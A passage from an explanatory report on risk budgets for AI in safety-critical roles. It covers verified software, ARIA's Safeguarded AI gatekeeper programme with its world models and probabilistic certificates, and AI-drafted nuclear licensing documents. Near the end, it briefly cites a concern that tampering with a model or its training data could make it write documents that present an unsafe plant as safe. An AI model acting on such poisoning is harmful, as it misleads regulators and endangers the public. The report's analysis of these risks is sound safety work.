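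VERINA has a similar problem. Ganguly and colleagues report that the company Harmonic resolved 183 of the 189 tasks, with its AI proving 160 of the original statements and disproving the other 23, which means that the supplied code and specification did not match in those 23. These mismatches were relatively easy to find because they produced a contradiction, but a specification that merely omits a requirement does not produce one.

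Asking a second AI to check the specification helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built two verified checkers for each file format, so that an error in one could show up as a disagreement between them. Independent reviewers who looked for counterexamples found errors that the agents' own tests had missed. Using different proof tools limited the risk of shared errors in the proofs, but the specifications had no similar protection. Two versions may contain the same misunderstanding, as with the AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues compared.

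### A budget line for a flawed argument

In a risk budget, all these doubts can go on one line. In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg split the probability of a disaster according to whether the argument for safety is sound. They were examining claims that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any argument that yields a tiny probability. In a simplified form:

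P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the argument is sound) + P(the argument is flawed) × P(harm if it is flawed)

For verified software, a flawed argument is one with an error in the model of the world, the specification, or the tools and hardware in the trusted base. Suppose engineers prove that a controller causes harm at most once in a billion missions, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a controller with a flawed argument would cause harm on 1 mission in 100. The total is

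1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/100 ≈ 1/100,000

The result is 10,000 times the proved figure, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument.

| Proved bound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of harm if it is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1 million |
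| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 400 |

Strengthening the proved bound from one in a billion to one in a trillion reduces the risk of harm by almost nothing. Engineers gain more by having outsiders review the specification or by adding a simple backup that does not depend on it. If a backup stops 99 out of 100 harmful failures, the chance of harm from a flawed argument falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, as in the fourth row. The last row uses roughly the error rate that Bursuc and colleagues found in their sample.

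Over 10,000 missions, the figures in the first row give an average of 0.1 accidents, but because a flaw in the argument would affect every copy of the controller, the likely outcomes are either no accidents or about 100. Early missions can therefore help show whether the argument is flawed, provided the flaw shows up in ordinary use. A controller that causes harm on 1 mission in 100 has only a 5% chance of completing 300 missions safely, so 300 safe missions would reduce the chance that the argument is flawed from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. If the flaw matters only in rare conditions, as FrodoKEM's did in its larger versions, the same 300 missions may reveal nothing.

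### Objections to putting a number on doubt

The 1 in 1,000 figure is much harder to justify than the proof. To support it from experience at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 comparable arguments in which nobody ever found a flaw, and AI-written proofs have no such record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the retraction rate of scientific papers as a rough guide, but a retracted paper has little in common with a wrong specification for a controller. The figure is therefore a degree of belief, like the probability that a simple program is perfect.

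"Flawed" also covers very different errors. A misleading comment in a specification may never hurt anyone, while a missing requirement could cause harm every day, so a single probability of harm for both means little. Engineers can reduce this problem by listing specification errors, tool errors and wrong assumptions about the environment separately in the risk budget. They then have more numbers to justify, but reviewers can examine what each one refers to.

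The estimate of 1 in 1,000 could itself be wrong, and so could any estimate of how wrong it is, but an engineer can still calculate the risk by averaging over the possibilities. If the chance of a flaw is thought equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200, which is much closer to the pessimistic figure.

The most practical difficulty is deciding which limit to compare the total with. The limit of one in a billion for airliners applies to calculations that leave out design errors. If engineers add a line to the budget for flawed arguments and keep the same limit, almost every design will fail, including types of aircraft with excellent safety records. If they leave the line out, readers may mistake one in a billion for the whole risk. Engineers can avoid both problems by comparing the proved figure with the existing limit and separately reporting their doubt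 about the argument, with the evidence for that doubt. The people who set the limit must then decide how much doubt to accept.

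## The Safeguarded AI programme: guarantees relative to a model of the world

A proof about software may need to describe only the computer, but a proof that a car will not hit anyone also needs a mathematical description of roads, weather and pedestrians. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call this description a world model and propose that AI systems in safety-critical roles should carry a quantitative guarantee that holds relative to it. David Dalrymple was then starting Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to find out whether this could work in practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that supports high-risk research, funded the programme.

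### World model, specification and verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable and how probable the unacceptable ones may be. The verifier checks whether the AI would meet the specification if the world behaved as the model predicts.

In the formal definition, a world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification φ assigns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the AI chooses actions) and a model m. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if it falls in a permitted range. For a risk budget, φ(π, m) could be the probability of a stated harm, and the permitted range would be everything below the budget's limit.

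The verifier may return a proof that the probability is zero, a sound upper bound on it, or an estimate that would converge on the right answer given unlimited computing time. An estimate of the last kind cannot go straight into a risk budget, because it may still be far from the right answer when an engineer has to use it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8, the verifier must at least measure how much of the space of possible states it has not yet covered.

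One of their examples is a self-driving car. Its world model describes the car's other parts, the surrounding road users, the road layout, the time of day and the weather. Experts write some of these descriptions, and a computer learns others from data. The specification is a ranked set of rules, so the car may cross a lane marking to avoid a pedestrian. The verifier must bound the probability that the car breaks a rule in any scenario the model covers.

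While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the fog is thicker than the model allows, a backup system takes over. It follows a shorter list of core rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the road. The car needs this backup because switching off its controller at speed would be dangerous.

Engineers can write a specification for a whole car even when they cannot write one for a component. Nobody has precisely defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not touch a person" is fairly easy to define.

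### How a certificate bounds the risk

For a system that involves chance, a verifier can use a certificate, which is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. If the certificate is valid, the system has the property that engineers want.

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near its normal level. According to the world model, whenever the level is above normal, it falls by 1 cm in the next minute with probability 10/11 and rises by 1 cm with probability 1/11. The tank overflows at 6 cm above normal. The level is now 2 cm above normal, and an engineer wants to bound the chance that the tank overflows before the level returns to normal.

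The certificate is a function V that gives each height h a danger score, here V(h) = 10^(h − 6). It has to meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 when the tank overflows.
- From any height in between, the average value of V a minute later is no higher than its value now.

At 2 cm, V is 1 in 10,000. A minute later, the height is 3 cm with probability 1/11 or 1 cm with probability 10/11, so the average is

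1/11 × 1/1,000 + 10/11 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000

which is no higher than before. The same calculation works at every other height. Since the average score can never rise, it is still at most 1 in 10,000 when the episode ends. An overflow adds at least 1 × P(overflow) to that average, and a safe ending cannot subtract anything. Therefore P(overflow) ≤ 1/10,000. The exact probability is 0.99 in 10,000, so the bound is very tight here.

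A supermartingale is a score whose average never rises. For a system with no randomness, engineers can use a barrier function, which is negative at the start and positive in every unsafe state. If they prove that the function can never go from negative to positive as the system runs, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is zero, relative to the model.

The bound of 1 in 10,000 covers one episode. If the water reaches 2 cm above normal 1,000 times a year, the budget must allow for up to 0.1 overflows a year.

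A power grid has too many variables for anyone to guess a formula like 10^(h − 6), so researchers train a neural network to serve as V. A verifier then checks the conditions for every state in the model, and any state that breaks them becomes a new training example. Ammann expects AI to do this search, as it already does for software proofs. ARIA's funded theory projects include one at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates.

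If the verifier has confirmed all three conditions, the bound is true even when the network is badly trained, though it may be useless. For example, a network that outputs 1 everywhere meets the conditions, but the resulting bound guarantees only that the probability of an overflow is at most 1.

### When the model may be wrong

If the real chance of a rise is 2/11 instead of 1/11, the tank overflows in about 2.3 episodes per 1,000. That is 23 times the proved bound, even though the proof is correct.

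One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model, which could allow any chance of a rise up to 2/11 without treating some values as more likely than others. This is Knightian uncertainty, in which people know the possibilities but not their probabilities. The verifier must then find a certificate that works in the worst case. V(h) = 4.5^(h − 6) is one, and it gives a bound of 1 in 410, which holds even if the chance changes from minute to minute within the range. This bound is about 24 times weaker because of the extra caution. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, with a model that includes a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of a prediction.

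They also give a rule for errors in the model. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a controller that acts once a second, an ε of one in a million gives a 0.36% chance of a model error within an hour and about 8% within a day. To support a limit of one in a million per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 in 10 billion. The rule is conservative because it counts every model error as harmful, whereas the formula for a flawed argument allows for errors that hurt nobody.

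Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a co-author of the 2024 paper, developed a bound for cases where several theories of the world are plausible. In "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" (2024), Bengio and colleagues start with a list of theories, give each a prior probability, and update these probabilities as data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at all times:

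P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the maximum over theories of [P(theory given the data) × P(harm under that theory)] ÷ (δ × prior probability of the true theory)

The bound works because data rarely make the true theory look much less probable than it did at the start. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The proof uses a supermartingale, as in the tank example, but here the score is 1 divided by the true theory's current probability.

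Suppose the true theory started with a probability of at least 1 in 100, and δ is also 1 in 100. The divisor is 1 in 10,000. To show that an action's probability of harm is below 1 in 1,000, the product in square brackets must be below 1 in 10 million for every theory. A theory that predicts that the action is certain to cause harm therefore blocks it until the data reduce the theory's probability below 1 in 10 million. A system that follows this rule would refuse many harmless actions.

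The 1% chance that the data are misleading also counts toward the risk budget. A total risk limit of one in a million would therefore need an even smaller δ, which makes the rule stricter. The bound also fails if the true theory is not on the list.

### From gatekeeper to cybersecurity

ARIA announced the programme in April 2024, as reported in The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), Dalrymple hoped to give AI the kind of safety assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple wanted a proved bound that covered design errors in the controller itself, which goes beyond current practice in aviation. But aviation and nuclear power can check their calculations against decades of operating experience, which a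 new AI system lacks.

Dalrymple's original thesis describes a "gatekeeper" built from advanced AI models. Some would help experts write the world model and specification, and others would search for proofs. Developers would train the controller to be easy to verify, and a backup would take over whenever verification failed. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one area, such as balancing the electricity grid, where full use could be worth billions of pounds. The larger hope was that rival countries might agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers, if these could deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and make advanced AI safe to release within 15 years.

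In April 2025, ARIA opened a call for a single organisation to receive £18 million for the machine-learning work, with support from Dalrymple and from Bengio, the programme's scientific director. It cancelled the award that autumn. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

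ARIA later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems as well. The original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have been the normal way to use it. According to ARIA's programme page, this assumption turned out to be false. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis attributes the new direction to the speed of AI progress and the lower chance of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It chose cybersecurity as the first application, partly because AI was making attacks cheaper.

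Cybersecurity also needs a much simpler world model. ARIA's call for proposals covers only attacks that consist of sending bits to a computer, so the model has to describe only the machine and its possible inputs. This excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that the attacks in scope account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide, so even perfect proofs would leave most of the worldwide cost in place.

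The change makes success more likely but moves the programme away from its original aim. A proof that an attacker cannot read a secret key is a formal guarantee about software, but it doesn't show that AI can run a power grid with a known, tiny probability of a blackout. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets and leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

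### Results so far

Nine British teams received funding in the first round of application projects, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAILS, studies the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's programme page, its members interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, identified promising uses and are now developing tools with industrial partners. This preparation is useful because a specification must capture what users need, but ARIA reports no proved bound or measured failure rate for the tools.

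ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, each team spends six weeks building and proving a component. ARIA then gives an independent team full access to the development work and a week to try to break the component. A final week is for reviewing the result and picking the next target. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so teams have had time for at most one full cycle.

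The number of successful attacks per cycle would be good evidence of how likely a proof is to rest on a flawed argument. But the attackers would need to record every attempt, including failures, and the targets will change between cycles.

### Can anyone model the physical world?

The most common objection to the approach is that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier carries into the bound. This keeps the bound valid but, as the tank example shows, can also weaken it, perhaps until it is useless.

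They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so adequate models must be possible. That may be true, but people would also have to be able to audit the model. The paper accepts that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable. It also notes that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics do not include.

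Their broadest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to critics who propose no method of their own, but some assumptions are much stronger than others. A road test relies on future traffic resembling the traffic in the test. A proof relies on the stronger assumption that a particular mathematical account of how traffic behaves is correct, and an error in that account can go unnoticed until an accident.

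Monitoring reduces this danger if the error shows up gradually. In 200 minutes with the water above normal, the tank's model predicts about 18 rises. If the true chance of a rise is twice as high, a monitor will count about 36 and can raise the alarm. But a burst pipe that raises the water every minute would overflow the tank in four minutes, so the tank still needs a simple overflow drain.

### Defining harm

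Specifying harm may be even harder than modelling the world. Dalrymple and colleagues use DNA synthesis machines as an example. Preventing a machine from making listed pathogens requires only the list and a reliable way to compare sequences with it, but preventing it from making any sequence somebody could use to cause disease requires a model of how molecules affect the body.

The paper starts from a general definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. The choice of default can therefore change whether an event counts as harmful. Suppose a medical AI fails to recommend a drug that would have saved a patient. The AI caused harm if the default is ordinary medical care, but not if the default is no treatment.

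Dalrymple's original thesis has a similar difficulty. Its example of a specification limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. For a grid controller, doing nothing might cause a blackout. The limit then doesn't cover anyone the blackout would have injured, even if the AI injures them in some other way. A specification for a grid should probably compare the AI with the existing control system instead.

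Engineers could replace harm with something easier to measure, such as hours without electricity. But an AI that optimises hard for a substitute measure may improve it in ways that make people worse off. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. Their reply is convincing for narrow tasks, where experts can settle each disagreement. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody yet has a specification of harm precise enough to prove anything about.

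### Who decides what risk is acceptable

A verifier can calculate whether a system meets a limit but not what the limit should be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, much as Farmer proposed for reactors. They expect written specifications to make public oversight easier, because outsiders can challenge a stated assumption.

In the thesis, Ammann treats the choice of limit as an open research problem and asks how it can be legitimate in the eyes of the people it affects. The programme includes work by social scientists on public deliberation and on mathematical rules for combining people's preferences. Different rules can produce very different limits. Suppose three equally large groups want to limit a certain accident to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average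 is about 1 in 27,000, nearly four times looser. Neither rule accounts for whether the group that wants the loosest limit receives the benefits while another group lives next to the plant.

After people agree on a limit, a regulator still has to know that a company's proof applies to the system it actually installed. Ammann lists this as another unsolved problem, which is harder when the company wants to keep the design secret. A controller with monthly software updates would need a way to tie each proof to one version.

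## Reactor safety documents and hazard analyses drafted by AI

Regulators judge a new reactor mostly from documents. When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed an application from NuScale, which designs small reactors, its staff spent more than 250,000 hours on about two million pages. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as a reason to let AI write some of the text. A language model can draft hundreds of pages in a day, but wrong numbers or missing hazards in those pages make any risk budget based on them less reliable.

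### The Idaho evaluation

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which AI wrote one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The Department of Energy uses this type of document to authorise reactors at its own sites. The chapter describes the plant and summarises its safety case. The plant was a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside DOME, a real test facility for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat.

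The drafting tool was an unfinished Microsoft product that ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. This was the only model the laboratory could use with the tool on the government's cloud. The tool splits source documents into chunks, finds the chunks that match the instructions for a section and passes them to the model. The sources included a hazard evaluation and a table of failure modes that engineers had already prepared, so the AI summarised their analysis rather than doing its own.

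For one section, on the plant's major structures, the evaluators gave the same instructions to two newer models, GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored each draft from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Quality | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
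| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The most serious factual error was in the limit on total leakage from the containment. The design document gives a limit of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. Both newer models gave this figure correctly, but GPT-4o's draft gave 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. If engineers used 10,500 as the pass mark for a leak test, they could accept a containment that leaked nearly twice as fast as assumed in the accident calculations.

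ChatGPT scored 5 for factual correctness even though its draft left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when conditions become abnormal. The evaluators counted the omission under technical semantics instead. A document with no false statements can therefore still lack one of the most important facts about a plant's safety.

The scores are judgements about a single section and can't be converted into error rates. Even if a section contained 30 checkable facts and all were correct, this would only show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 10%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the models from those of the software around them, because GPT-4o ran inside Microsoft's tool and the other two ran in ordinary chatbots. The evaluators mainly blamed GPT-4o, which is plausible, but the tool's search function also couldn't read tables or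 images. Newer models have superseded all three.

The software's settings also affected the content. When the evaluators let the tool use loosely related text, the draft included features common at nuclear sites, such as decontamination facilities, that the sources did not clearly support for this site. When they allowed only the closest matches, the draft left out the figures for wind and snow loads. An error rate measured under some settings may therefore not apply to others. Most settings had only one sample, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

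Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter from Microsoft's tool. They found it wordy and repetitive, with few numbers and leftover fragments of the AI agents' conversations. One reviewer objected to a power of 600 megawatts, 30 times DOME's limit. The draft also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor. An invented safety system is particularly dangerous in a risk calculation. If an analyst copied one into an event tree and assumed that it fails once in 100 demands, the calculated frequency of an accident that the system was supposed to prevent would be 100 times too low.

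The reviewers nevertheless estimated that starting from this draft could save about 50% of the writing time. That is believable for a first draft, since the people who produced it were not nuclear safety specialists and had not asked any to help write the instructions. But the estimate is the reviewers' opinion, and the evaluation does not compare how long two teams took to finish the same chapter.

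The laboratory originally planned a more demanding evaluation, in which independent experts would score the AI's document against one that the Department of Energy had already approved, and department staff would carry out a mock review. The evaluators instead chose a new document format, for which no earlier example was available, and the published evaluation does not include a mock review. Lacich's *AI For Permitting*, a set of slides from Microsoft and the laboratory for an NRC workshop, also lists an aim to "quantify error rates", but the evaluation does not report any.

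### A 208-page licence document in one day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a second demonstration, with the company Everstar. Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, converted safety documents for the same hypothetical reactor into part of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in about a day, which the department says normally takes a team four to six weeks.

According to the department, an expert checked the document for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and found quality, rigour and depth. A department spokesperson gave a more modest account in Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), saying that the expert considered the document "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will correct. Neither account names the expert or gives the number of errors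 found.

The spokesperson also acknowledged that Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. For example, a coolant might normally run at 700 to 750 degrees and have a safety limit of 900. A document that gave 750 as the safety limit could cause unnecessary shutdowns, while one that gave 900 as the top of the normal range could lead operators to run the plant with no margin. Both numbers would appear in the source, so a reviewer who only compared figures would miss either mistake.

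A count of errors would have been more informative than the expert's impression. If the document contained 2,000 checkable statements, a reviewer could pick 299 at random and compare them with the sources. If the reviewer found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was at most 1%, which would still allow up to 20 errors. The department plans a scoring system that will give Gordian's output a confidence grade, and a second AI agent that will check documents against NRC guidance.

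Gordian also listed information that the application needed but the sources lacked. The department considers this an advantage, because human reviewers can miss such gaps through several rounds of review. However, a missing value is easier to notice than a missing hazard, because the NRC's guidance specifies which values an application must contain but cannot list every way a new design might fail.

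### Experiments in which AI finds the hazards

A language model can also draft the hazard analysis itself, such as a fault tree or a failure mode table, which lists each part, how it can fail and what happens if it does. It can also carry out STPA, a method developed by Nancy Leveson that covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For a cooling pump, an analyst would ask what happens if the controller fails to start it, starts it when it should not, starts it too late or stops it too soon. STPA can identify the entries a risk budget needs, but it doesn't provide their probabilities.

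In 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues had ChatGPT apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand, and compared its results with those of human experts. ChatGPT was too unreliable on its own, but when people worked with it in a carefully designed process, the results could be better than the experts'. That same year, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. They graded its answers and concluded that it might help a human analyst. Grading only the answers it gave can reveal false hazards but not missed ones.

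These results are weak evidence about current models. The 2026 tests on car hazards by Wu and colleagues used much newer models, which usually described hazards plausibly but often graded them wrongly. There is also little evidence on how AI affects the people who check its work. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes a NASA review of proposals to use language models to write or assess the arguments in safety cases. The NASA researchers found no study that compared the costs of different ways of doing this or measured how automation affects the performance of human supervisors.

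A useful experiment would count the hazards an AI misses and the ones it invents, using a reference list. If a system has 50 known hazards and the AI lists 60, of which 45 are real, it has missed five and invented 15. The false hazards waste reviewers' time and may take part of the risk budget from real ones, but reviewers can see them and strike them out. The experiment would also need human analysts given the same documents and the same amount of time, since people miss hazards too.

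Real projects have no complete list of hazards to check against, but engineers can estimate how many are missing by comparing two independent analyses. Suppose an analyst finds 40 hazards and an AI finds 35, of which 28 are on both lists. The AI found 70% of the analyst's hazards. If it also found 70% of all hazards, there are 35/0.7 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 47, so about three are missing from both.

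This calculation assumes that the hazards one of them misses are no harder than average for the other to find. If the system has ten more hazards that appear in no textbook or accident report, both will probably miss them, and the estimate will still be three when the true number is 13. The estimate is even less reliable when both lists come from the same AI. Two lists of 35 hazards with 34 in common would suggest that almost nothing is missing, but they may match only because the model makes the same omissions each time. Redundant pumps have the same problem, because shared causes of failure limit how much a second pump improves reliability.

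### Why a missed hazard matters more than a wrong number

Suppose a reactor's limit on core damage is 10 times in 100,000 years, and the hazards on its list add up to 6. If one hazard was listed as 1 but should be 1.9, an error about as large as the one in the Idaho leak limit, the true total is 6.9, which is still within the limit. But if the analysts overlooked a hazard that damages the core 5 times in 100,000 years, the true total is 11, which exceeds the limit.

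Engineers also have better ways to find wrong numbers than to find missing hazards. They can compare each figure with its source, or multiply each entry by ten to see which ones could push the total over the limit. In this example, raising an entry from 1 to 10 would bring the total to 15, so a careful team would check that entry again. A missing hazard has no entry to multiply, so it adds nothing to the total however cautious the calculation is. Nobody designs a safeguard specifically for it or watches for early signs of it once the plant is running.

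A team with limited time to check an AI's draft should spend more of it looking for hazards the draft leaves out than correcting its figures. A wrong number can still do more harm than a missed hazard, since an entry that is too low by a factor of 1,000 can hide a serious danger, and some missed hazards are trivial. General protection such as a containment building also helps against causes that nobody listed.

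### Guerra and Khlaaf's objections

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, safety specialists who support nuclear energy, argue that generative AI is unsuitable for licensing documents. British regulators require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" at a site. Guerra and Khlaaf's main argument is that the documents should record this understanding, which engineers gain by comparing designs and working out why the plant is safe. An operator could submit a good document written by AI and still not understand its own reactor, much as the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case produced paperwork without controlling the fire risk.

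This objection is strongest where AI does the hazard analysis and weaker for a job like Everstar's, which mostly rearranged the results of an analysis that experts had already written. But even when rearranging a document, an engineer may notice conflicting statements that they might miss if they only read the finished version.

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that language models are too inaccurate. They cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. The comparison is not very informative, because the models are old and the test, unlike drafting tools, did not give them documents to draw on. The Idaho leak limit is better evidence for their case, because GPT-4o's draft gave a wrong figure even though the correct one was in the project's documents.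 Both newer models got it right, however, so the problem may not be permanent.

A third argument is that human reviewers may miss the remaining errors. People tend to trust a computer's output too much, which psychologists call automation bias, and fluent text makes subtle mistakes harder to notice. Suppose an engineer's draft contains ten errors and a reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving one. If an AI's draft also contains ten, but the reviewer reads it less sceptically and catches only 70%, three remain. The AI would have to make about a third as many errors as the engineer for the final document to be equally accurate.

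Guerra and Khlaaf expect that a review careful enough to overcome this bias would take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The Idaho reviewers expected AI to save time on safety documents. Neither figure is conclusive, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 for a different kind of work and the Idaho figure is an estimate.

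They also worry that tampering with a model or its training data might cause it to write documents that make an unsafe plant look safe, and that giving AI companies access to sensitive reactor designs could help other countries or groups build nuclear weapons. The AI Now Institute, the research group where Khlaaf works, goes further in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

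### How developers and the Energy Department defend AI drafting

The Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". It wants AI to write first drafts so that specialists can spend their time refining and reviewing them. In the Everstar project, experts wrote instructions that required the tool to cite its sources and check its own work. Microsoft argues that AI makes licensing more consistent and links design assumptions to the plant's operating performance. It reports that the reactor company Aalo Atomics cut the work of permitting by 92% with Microsoft's tool.

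Citations address some of the concern about accuracy, because a reviewer can follow each one and find a wrong leak limit in minutes. They do not help with omissions, and saving 92% of the work does not show that the documents are as good. The phrase "experts validate" also rests on the assumption that experts will catch the errors, which Guerra and Khlaaf dispute. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in drafts labelled as written by a person or by AI.

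The two sides also disagree about how much of the time spent on licensing is useful. In slides for the NRC, Microsoft calls licensing "the single biggest bottleneck" for new nuclear projects. In the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra replies that nuclear energy is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.

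Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, reports an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors, which found that 95% of exchanges between the NRC and applicants involved no issue that blocked progress. Dave proposes that AI agents handle such exchanges. This could save a lot of time, but a person or an AI would first have to identify them correctly. At that rate, about 50 in every 1,000 exchanges would involve a blocking issue, and if the AI wrongly treated one of those 50 as routine, a serious problem would bypass the experts. Even exchanges with no blocking issue may teach the regulator how the plant works.

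In 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf criticises a proposal in Energy Department slides to eliminate human intervention. This would remove the expert review that the department's own defence relies on.

### What nuclear regulators require

The NRC has no separate approval process for documents written with AI. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*, the NRC evaluates how companies use AI in activities it already regulates, rather than regulating AI as a standalone technology. Its long-standing rules require the information in an application to be complete and accurate in all material respects. An applicant is therefore as responsible for an AI's mistake, such as inventing a leak limit or omitting a major hazard, as for an engineer's.

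In 2023 and 2024 the NRC examined its regulations and more than 500 guides to find out whether they could accommodate AI. It concluded that they were generally sufficient but that some areas might need clearer guidance. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the agency was then considering whether to write one central guide for its own staff and for applicants. The NRC's November 2026 summary of its work still describes such guidance as a possibility. (Its website now calls AI "super intelligence", as the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains, because of an executive order from September 2026.)

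A rule the NRC completed in October 2026 makes conversions like Everstar's more useful. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies may support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy Department or the Department of War. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and they remain responsible for meeting every requirement. An AI that converts the documents could easily carry over a statement that was true of the demonstration but not of the commercial plant. For example, it may repeat a desert test site's finding of no flood hazard in the application for a plant beside a river.

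In 2024, the NRC and the British and Canadian regulators jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications. The principles are guidance, not a licensing requirement. In Britain, an operator must demonstrate an understanding of the hazards no matter who or what drafts the safety case, so an operator who could not explain an AI's analysis would not meet this duty.

In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) call for people to declare their use of AI in every part of nuclear work. Declarations would let regulators compare the errors in AI-assisted and conventional applications, though they would not make the documents more accurate. After a few years, regulators could replace estimates like Idaho's with measured error rates for particular tools and tasks.

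Regulators are using AI as well. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports an NRC official's account of faster reviews. Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describes an NRC tool that helps staff assess requests to raise a reactor's output, and stresses that it supports professional judgement rather than replacing it. If the applicant and the regulator rely on similar models, the draft and the review could miss the same hazards. The NRC could reduce that risk by having its staff write their own list of hazards before they read the applicant's or consult an AI.

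## Road vehicles: a failure budget for a neural network that brakes

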